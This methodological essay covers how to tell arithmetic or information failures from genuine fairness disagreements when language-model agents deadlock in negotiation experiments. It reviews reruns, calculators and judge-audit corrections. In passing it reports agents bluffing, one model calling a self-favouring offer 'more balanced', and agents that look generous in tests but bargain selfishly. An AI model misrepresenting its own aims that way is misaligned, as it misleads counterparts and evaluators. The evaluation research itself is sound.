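Nobody seems to have published this full set of reruns for language model negotiations. The closest experiment, in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* by Yiheng Yao, Chelsea Zou and Robert Hawkins, changed what agents knew instead of correcting their mistakes.

In the resource game described earlier, each agent has three private projects and $18 per round to spend on resources from a shared supply, such as ten units of wood, ten of stone and six of gold. The agents exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. A game lasts four rounds.

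The researchers tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six possible pairings, over 720 games and 2,880 rounds. They varied how much the agents' interests conflicted by setting the ratio of the best joint reward to the sum of what each agent could earn with the supply to itself at about 0.5, 0.8 or 1. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get everything they want. The researchers kept only scenarios that every model had solved alone, in a single attempt with full information.

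The agents' combined demands exceeded the supply in 15.7 per cent of rounds, leaving both with nothing, which is the closest this game comes to an impasse. The rate was 24.7 per cent when interests conflicted most and 6.9 per cent when they were fully compatible. In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both agents asked for the same quantity of a shared resource. In about half of those rounds, or 6.1 per cent of the total, the agents earned less than the best joint reward. The researchers call this pattern "perfunctory fairness".

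They then ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini in which both agents could see all the project details from the start. The table compares these with the same pair's ordinary games.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splits with suboptimal results | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Demands that exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Incompatible beliefs about the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
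| Abandoned agreements | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor allocations repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Rounds with the best joint outcome | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Share of the best joint reward earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |

When the agents could see their partners' projects, suboptimal equal splits fell from about 24 of 480 rounds to 8. Agents that believed in equal quantities would have kept asking for them, so in this pair some of what looked like fairness was a shortcut the agents took when they lacked information. An evaluator who saw only the private games might have reported it as a belief in equal splits.

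The agents may still have been aiming for equality. An agent aiming for equal rewards might reasonably propose equal quantities while it had no information about its partner's projects, and stop doing so once it could calculate both rewards. To distinguish this from indifference to equality, the evaluator would have to check whether the new allocations made the two rewards more equal.

The experiment also provides little evidence about arithmetic errors, because it supplied missing information and didn't correct any sums, and the researchers had already removed scenarios that a model failed to solve alone. That screening doesn't rule out arithmetic errors completely, but they would probably cause more of the failures in an evaluation without it.

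When the agents could see each other's projects, they almost never argued about the facts, according to the judge model that labelled the rounds. But they didn't reach the best joint outcome any more often, and they abandoned agreements almost as frequently as before. They also became twice as likely to repeat a poor allocation. The researchers think the agents settled on a plan early and then had no reason to reconsider it.

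Two smaller tests paired Qwen 3.5 Flash with Claude 4.5 Sonnet in the most competitive scenarios. When the prompt told the agents to begin by sharing their project details, demands that exceeded the supply fell from 28.7 to 17.5 per cent of rounds, and the rate of the best joint outcome rose from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent. When the prompt told them to reason about the other party's goals, that rate fell to 16.3 per cent. The samples are small, but they suggest that adding an instruction can change the results by itself, which is another reason to include an irrelevant correction.

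### Seeing the other side's limit

The agents above could see each other's projects, but an evaluator might also show them exactly how much each side stands to gain. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten frontier models. In their bargaining game, two copies of a model negotiate the price of an item. The seller has a cost *c*, the buyer has a value *v*, and any price *p* between *c* and *v* benefits both. One version of the game tells the agents only whether such a price exists, while the other shows them both *c* and *v*.

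A rescaled Nash product, 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)², measures how evenly the agents share the gains. It is 1 when the gains are equal and 0 when one side gets everything. The table shows two of the models at message limits where the contrast was large.

| Model | Agreement, limited information | Agreement, full information | Balance of deals, limited | Balance of deals, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
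| GPT-5.1, four messages | 70% | 93.3% | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 0.17 |

A score of 0.84 corresponds to a 70/30 division of the gains, and 0.24 to about 94/6. Full information therefore led to more settlements, but these often gave nearly all the gains to one side, usually the one that moved first. With six messages and full information, Grok 4.7 captured 98.7 per cent of the gains as a seller when it started the talks, and 17.4 per cent when it responded.

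In many of these negotiations, the extra information probably showed the first mover how much it could demand, but an evaluator who counted only agreements would conclude that the information had resolved misunderstandings. The effect depends on the model. When Erdogan and colleagues allowed six messages and scored failed talks as 0, full information raised the average score of seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.71 to 0.83.

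Full information can also prevent deals. In a separate game, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without discussion. When the agents could see everyone's exact values and costs instead of only their ranking, Claude Opus 5.5's share of the available gains fell from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent, and Grok 4.7's fell from 97.4 to 62.1 per cent. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so their prices no longer overlapped. If agents still disagree when they have full information, the evaluator can't conclude that they have different fairness rules, because they may just have become greedier.

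Giving agents more information sometimes prevented errors they already knew enough to avoid, even though no one corrected them. In the bargaining game, Claude Sonnet 5 always knew its own cost or value, so accepting a deal that left it worse off than no trade was an error. It tried to accept such a deal in 8.9 per cent of negotiations when it knew nothing about its counterpart's figure, in 5.6 per cent when it knew whether a beneficial price existed, and in none when it had full information.

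Erdogan and colleagues also describe two cases in which agents corrected each other while trading resources. In one, GPT-5.1 wrongly said that no beneficial trade existed. Gemini challenged the claim and secured the best possible exchange. In the other, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised its own share of the gains from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. Its counterpart objected, and they reached a more even agreement. A better deal followed each correction, but without rerunning the negotiations uncorrected, there is no way to know what would have happened otherwise.

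An agent given the right information may not use it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), agents were told what the other side valued and described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but the informed side didn't reliably get better results. Opening offers influenced the final terms much more strongly. If a corrected rerun fails, the evaluator should check whether the agent used the corrected figure before treating the dispute as a disagreement over fairness.

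### Calculators, solvers and running notes

Several studies have moved part of the calculation or record-keeping out of the conversation. None seems to have given both sides the same neutral calculator and compared agreement rates, so the evidence about such a rerun is indirect.

*Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) had code set a buyer's price offers and used the model only to put them into words. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) gave one side in the camping game a solver that searches for good offers. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) had five agents negotiate a regulation over 15 turns and let each keep private notes on concessions, the state of the talks and open issues.

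| Study | What changed | Agreement without it | Agreement with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Code sets the buyer's offers | 26.67% | 88.88% |
| Kwon and colleagues | One side uses a solver | 96% | 84% |
| Andric | Agents write their own notes | 0.3% (1 of 315) | 78% (141 of 180) |

The code in the buyer study set the offers as well as doing the arithmetic. The rise in deals therefore shows that the models had been making poor offers, but not whether they had miscalculated or simply not conceded. The study also used old models.

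The solver, by contrast, reduced agreement. It looked for offers that maximised the agent's own points plus a variable share of its partner's, and the agent then chose among them using bargaining tactics. In successful negotiations, the agent's average score rose from 20.75 to 24.31, while its partner's fell from 16.83 to 14.50. All the walk-aways came after the partner refused to concede. Better calculation on one side can therefore cause more impasses if the agent uses it to demand more, so the calculator rerun needs to give both sides a calculator and let them choose their own objectives.

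Andric's result is the most striking, but better arithmetic can't explain it because the agents had no numerical payoffs. The notes may have helped agents recognise how close they were to a deal. They may also have encouraged compromise, because two of the five headings were about concessions. Most negotiations still ended in compromise after the word "concession" was removed from the headings, so the wording alone doesn't explain the effect.

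In another test with one Gemini model, the software gave the agents a summary of each party's concessions and the number of turns left. The agents made counterproposals on all 225 turns of the 15 negotiations and never agreed. The summary contained less than the agents' own notes, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result suggests that putting verified totals in a prompt may have no effect if the agents don't work with them. An evaluator could ask each agent to restate the totals before its next offer, and should log whether it uses the calculator.

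Albayaydh and Zhao tested software that checks each structured offer before delivering it. The check made efficiency more consistent, reducing its standard deviation from 0.152 to 0.083 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.066 to 0.058 for Llama 4 Scout. It couldn't increase the agreement rate, because both models already reached a deal in every structured negotiation without it.

Their design requires the shares that the two agents claim in their latest proposals to add up to no more than the whole, which would be a mistake in a correction test. If A claims $70 of the $120 and B then claims $60, the software would reject B's message, even if B sincerely believes in an equal split. A checker should reject an offer only when the shares within that offer don't add up.

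In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) required agents to calculate their payoff before acting and to submit offers through structured commands. Across 15,000 negotiations, each of the five models broke its own price limit in less than 1 per cent of cases where a beneficial deal was possible. This is encouraging, but the benchmark didn't test agents without the required calculation, and calculating a payoff from a price takes only one subtraction.

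Giving the models a good calculator may lower the agreement rate. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, and 98.9 per cent ended in agreement. However, the weakest of three model tiers accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Liang and Xu recommend automated profit checks for weaker models, which would block many of these contracts and cause some negotiations to fail. When rerunning negotiations with a calculator, the evaluator should therefore count only deals that benefit both sides. Otherwise, a drop in agreement caused by better arithmetic could be mistaken for a new source of conflict.

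## Classifying each dispute and reporting the totals

The table shows how the evaluator uses the solo tests, the audit of the figures, the reruns, and each agent's demands in other scenarios to assign each confirmed impasse one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Errors | Corrected rerun | Fairness rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | A wrong figure explains at least one demand | Settles | No evidence needed |
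| Normative disagreement | No error affects either demand | Not needed | Good evidence that the agents follow different rules |
| Both | A wrong figure explains at least one demand | Still fails | Good evidence that the agents follow different rules once the figures are right |
| Undetermined | Any other combination | Any result | Any evidence |

The evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as "settles". One option is to count an impasse as settled if the negotiators agree in at least four of five reruns with the right figure and in at most one of five with an irrelevant correction. If the two corrections really have the same effect, an impasse will pass this test by luck at most 3.5 per cent of the time.

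A normative disagreement needs positive evidence, because an agent whose figures contain no visible error may still have bluffed or miscalculated silently. Before concluding that an agent follows a fairness rule, the evaluator should check four things:

1. The agent named or described the rule when it first justified its demand.
2. The demand matches the reference answer for that rule, and any working is correct.
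3. The agent's demands fit the same rule when the payoffs change, including when another rule would give it more.
4. The agent can also compute its counterpart's rule in a solo test.

The third check identifies agents that pick whichever rule pays them most. Suppose A and B share $120, with outside options of $30 and $10 and contributions of $40 and $20, respectively. B does best under an equal split, which gives it $60, while A does best under a split in proportion to outside options, which gives it $90. An agent that asks for $60 in B's role and $90 in A's role does not consistently favor equal splits. The fourth check is the competence floor from the solo tests.

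As an example of "both", suppose A wants a split by contributions and asks for $80. B says it wants equal gains but leaves out the outside options and asks for $60, so the demands exceed the total by $20. With the right figures, B would ask for $50, which reduces the excess to $10 but doesn't end the dispute.

The evaluator should record a reason for each undetermined verdict, such as missing calculations, signs of bluffing, or a wrong guess about a private payoff. Some of these disputes may become classifiable after more reruns, but others never will.

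### When ignoring the outside options may be deliberate

Suppose B says that the two sides should "share the gain equally" and asks for $60 of the $120. It may have forgotten the outside options, or it may think they shouldn't count.

The case for a slip is that a gain normally means an improvement over what someone would otherwise have had. If B meant that, it should have subtracted $30 and $10 before dividing. B would probably also have mentioned the outside options if it had considered them, since A gives up three times as much as B by agreeing.

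The $60 answer could reflect a considered view of fairness, because a good outside option often comes from luck or market power, and many people think a fair division shouldn't reward either. B could also be using "the gain" to mean the $120 that the project earns. If so, an evaluator who marks $60 as an error has assumed that the Nash rule is correct, although the evaluation was supposed to find out which rule the agent follows.

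A rerun can include the solo test's question about gains and its answer in a private note to B: at $60 each, A would gain $30 and B would gain $50. If B still defends $60, it probably holds that view. If B changes its demand, a slip is more likely, but B may also have started to care about gains because of the note. When B's explanation and the rerun conflict, the verdict should be "undetermined".

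### Errors that favour the agent making them

People often make mistakes that suit them. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 49 pairs of business students the same 27 pages about a traffic accident. One student in each pair played a plaintiff suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. They had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't settle, a judge's ruling decided the case.

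Before negotiating, the students guessed the ruling and earned a reward if they came close. In the ordinary condition, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 9 of 26 pairs (35 per cent) failed to settle. In the other condition, each student first listed the weaknesses in their own case. The average difference was $4,676, and only 1 of 23 pairs (4 per cent) failed to settle.

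Other research also links this bias to failed negotiations. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found that the size of negotiators' biases strongly predicted how long a simulated strike lasted. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments and a field study of Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards, and concludes that self-serving judgments of fairness cause impasses and that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

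These mistakes are hard to classify. The students' guesses look like capability failures, because there was a right answer ($30,560), the students had a reason to find it, and thinking about neglected evidence brought their guesses closer together. But the same bias affects opinions that have no right answer. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. Participants who imagined working ten hours thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten-hour worker, while those who imagined working seven thought $30.29 was. Pay in proportion to hours would be $35.71, and equal pay would be $25. On average, people favoured proportional pay more when they would be the one paid more, and neither answer required an arithmetic mistake.

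If correcting a self-serving figure settles the dispute, the evaluator should record a capability failure and note which side the error favoured. If the agent accepts the correction but gives a new reason for demanding the same $60, the wrong figure probably wasn't the cause. The agent may have been aiming for $60 from the start, so the evaluator should record the dispute as "undetermined" unless the agent passes the four checks for following a rule.

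To find out whether an agent's errors tend to favour it, the evaluator should have the agent play both roles and count its errors in negotiations that reach agreement as well as those that don't. If 15 of 20 independent errors favour the agent, the pattern is unlikely to be chance, because errors equally likely to favour either side would favour the agent at least 15 times in 20 only about 2 per cent of the time.

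Warning an agent about the bias may not help. In research on people, participants who were told about the bias expected it in their counterpart but seemed to think themselves immune, and they settled no more often. It may be better to rerun the negotiation after asking each agent to list the weaknesses in its own position. But language models may make self-serving errors for different reasons than people do, and the request might also make them more willing to concede. The rerun therefore needs a comparison in which the agents write an equally long list about something irrelevant.

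### Agreements that hide a conflict

When an agreement rests on two errors, correcting only one may not reveal the conflict. Suppose A believes in splitting by contribution, which should give A $80, but misreads B's contribution as $40 and asks for $60. B believes in equal gains, which should give B $50, but leaves out the outside options and also asks for $60. They agree on $60 each, and an evaluator might wrongly report that both believe in equal splits.

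With both errors corrected, A asks for $80 and B for $50, which together is $10 more than they have. If the evaluator corrected only B's error, the demands would be $60 and $50, so A and B would still agree and the conflict would stay hidden. The evaluator should therefore correct every error at once when rerunning agreements. If one in 20 of the 120 recorded agreements in the earlier example hid a conflict, there would be six hidden conflicts, compared with 18 confirmed impasses.

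One agent's errors can cancel out too. Under the Nash rule, B's share depends only on the difference between the outside options. If B misreads them as $40 and $20 instead of $30 and $10, it still asks for the correct $50. These errors didn't affect this dispute, but the evaluator should record them because they could affect a different calculation.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

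An evaluator with hundreds of choices by the same agent can fit a statistical model to all of them instead of judging each dispute separately. The method of Abels and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is called the Preference-Behavior Model. Its first part gives each outcome a score:

*U* = (*w*[(1 − *g*)*X* + *gY*] − *k*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*) / 10

Here *X* is the agent's money, *Y* is its partner's money and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weights on money (*w*), inequality (*k*) and the environment (*v*) satisfy *w* + |*k*| + *v* = 1, and *k* is negative for an agent that likes inequality. The number *g* is the share of *w* that goes to the partner's money. An agent with *g* = 0 directly values only its own money, and one with *g* = ½ values both agents' money equally.

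The other part turns these scores into choices. Besides discounting, short planning, repetition and random picks, it allows for imprecise choices. Precision controls how strongly the agent favours actions with higher scores. If a self-interested agent chooses between two actions in the last round and one pays a token more, it picks that one about 88 per cent of the time at a precision of 20, and half the time at a precision of zero. The full probability of an action is

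*P* = (1 − *r*)[(1 − *o*)*P*(full) + *oP*(one)] + *r* / *N*

where *r* is the chance of a random pick, *o* is the chance of looking only one round ahead, and *N* is the number of available actions. *P*(full) and *P*(one) are the probabilities of the action when the agent plans to the end of the game and when it plans one round ahead.

The software then estimates which combinations of preferences and errors best explain the observed choices. An agent that contributes little to a shared fund may not care about its partner, or it may have failed to think about later rounds. Because the software estimates preferences and errors together, its estimate of the agent's preferences reflects uncertainty about the agent's planning.

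Abels and colleagues applied this to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three games of one to five rounds with a scripted partner whose strategy it knew, and both players received ten tokens per round:

| Game | Choice in each round | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | How much to contribute | A contribution returns less than it costs the contributor but also benefits the partner |
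| Collective risk | How much to contribute | If contributions fall below a threshold, both players may lose some of the money they kept |
| Common-pool resource | How much effort to put into extracting a shared resource | Heavy use lowers returns and can make the resource collapse |

The researchers fitted the model to some scenarios and tested it on others. It predicted choices better than both the version that assumed optimal planning and one that took the preferences directly from the agents' instructions and estimated only the errors. When they used estimates from one game to predict choices in another, the predictions were usually at least as accurate as those that assumed the agents acted perfectly on their instructions.

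The standard preference tests made the agents look more generous than they were in the games. With no instructions about what to value, all three agents appeared in the tests to care about their partner's money roughly as much as their own, but in the games the estimate of *g* was close to zero. The gap remained in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't fully explain it. An evaluator relying on these tests could mistake an agent that bargains selfishly for one that cares about both sides.

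The method can't distinguish every error from a preference. Suppose B applies the Nash rule in 20 negotiations over money, and an evaluator adapts the method to estimate which fairness rule B follows. If B leaves the outside options out of its calculation in four negotiations, the other 16 demands match the Nash split, so the estimate will probably be the Nash rule with some noise. If B leaves them out in all 20, every demand is half the total, and the estimate will be an equal split with no noise. More negotiations of the same kind would make the evaluator more confident in that wrong estimate.

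Random errors were common in older models. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024 in games where players send each other money. The models' reactions to their counterparts' moves looked random rather than stable. A noise term can account for errors like these, but not for a mistake that a model makes every time.

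Adding a parameter for forgotten outside options would help only in scenarios where this mistake can be distinguished from an equal split, such as the one with three indivisible goods. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. They also warn that an agent's wrong expectations about a partner could distort its estimated preferences. In a negotiation, this could happen whenever B guesses A's private outside option incorrectly.

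### Correcting the count for audit mistakes

The audit also makes mistakes, which affect the totals. Suppose it flags 50 of 200 impasses as containing an error that affects a demand. People check a sample by hand and find that the audit catches 80 per cent of the true errors, which is its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the impasses that have no such error, so its specificity is 90 per cent.

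If *N* impasses really contain an error, the audit should flag about 0.8*N* + 0.1(200 − *N*) of them, or 20 + 0.7*N*. Setting this equal to 50 gives *N* ≈ 43. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the general version of this formula for judge models:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.214, or about 43 of the 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that statisticians have long used the same formula to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

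The correction changes the total by only seven, but many individual verdicts are wrong. About 34 of the 50 flags are real errors and 16 are false alarms, and the audit misses another nine errors. The formula can't identify which impasses were misclassified, so people still need to check individual cases.

The confidence interval should reflect uncertainty about the audit's accuracy as well as about the sample of impasses. Lee and colleagues calculate the standard error as

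√[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *c* − 1)

where *f* is the flagged share of *n* impasses, *t* is the corrected share, *s* is the sensitivity and *c* is the specificity. The hand-checked sample contains *m*₁ impasses with an error and *m*₀ without one. If there are 50 of each, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points. With their adjustments for small samples, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 6 to 34 per cent, or 12 to 68 of the 200 impasses. An evaluator who treated the 50 flags as exact would report a much narrower range of about 38 to 62.

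Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, because most impasses contain no error. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the sample, the evaluator should check about twice as many impasses without an error as with one, which would narrow the interval slightly.

The audit's accuracy can also differ between models. Suppose it flags 50 of 200 impasses for each of two models, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent for both. It catches 80 per cent of the first model's errors but only 40 per cent of the second's, because the second model shows less of its working. The corrected figure for the second model is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 50 per cent, or 100 impasses, compared with 43 for the first. An evaluator who used the same accuracy figures for both models would report no difference.

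*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can even reverse their ranking. Two judge models marked answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the results corrected with shared error rates put it about 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Neither confidence interval included zero.

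One reason was that the judges were poor at marking Gemma 3's answers. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 on these answers, and zero is no better than guessing. The formula divides by this number, so when it is small, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. Fiedler recommends publishing this number for each model, along with the difference between models, and making weaker claims when the number is low.

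Fiedler got better results by starting with the rate in a hand-checked sample from each model and adjusting it using the judge's labels on the rest. This method put Gemma 3 ahead, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8. However, Lee and colleagues show that a closely related method is biased when the share of errors in the hand-checked sample differs from the share in the full set. A sample with 50 impasses of each kind would differ in this way, so the formula above is the better choice there. With a random sample from each model, Fiedler's method is probably safer. Neither method is necessary if the evaluator checks every impasse by hand.

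### What to publish

The undetermined share affects every other percentage. Suppose the 200 impasses receive these verdicts:

| Verdict | Impasses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | 26 | 13% |
| Normative disagreement | 60 | 30% |
| Both | 6 | 3% |
| Undetermined | 108 | 54% |

If the other verdicts are right, between 66 and 174 of the impasses (33 to 87 per cent) involve a normative disagreement. Leaving out the undetermined cases gives a single figure of 72 per cent (66 of 92), but that figure applies to all the impasses only if the undetermined cases resemble the rest. They may not, since disputes are more likely to be left undetermined when the agents show little working. The evaluator should therefore publish the full range.

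Readers also need enough detail to check the verdicts:

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Fairness rules | The exact formulas, and whether each one counts outside options |
| Tolerance | The margin for a match, and how often a random demand would match some rule |
| Agents | Model versions, prompts, planning software and turn limits |
| Counts | The number of negotiations left after each check, from recorded failures to final verdicts |
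| Audit accuracy | Sensitivity and specificity for each model, and the size of the hand-checked sample |
| Reruns | The number of each kind, and how many settled |
| Intervals | The sources of uncertainty they cover |
| Transcripts | All messages, any private reasoning, the true payoffs and the software's record of the outcome |

Intervals are often too narrow because evaluators run the same scenario many times and treat every run as independent, when ten negotiations with the same payoffs may all fail for the same reason. Abels and colleagues avoid this by resampling whole scenarios instead of individual rounds when they calculate intervals for their predictions.

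For ambiguous cases, the evaluator should publish the totals under each reasonable interpretation. If 15 agents ignored the outside options without giving a reason, the evaluator should report one total of capability failures that counts all 15 as slips and another that counts none of them. Readers who disagree with the evaluator about what counts as an error can also use the transcripts to reclassify the disputes.
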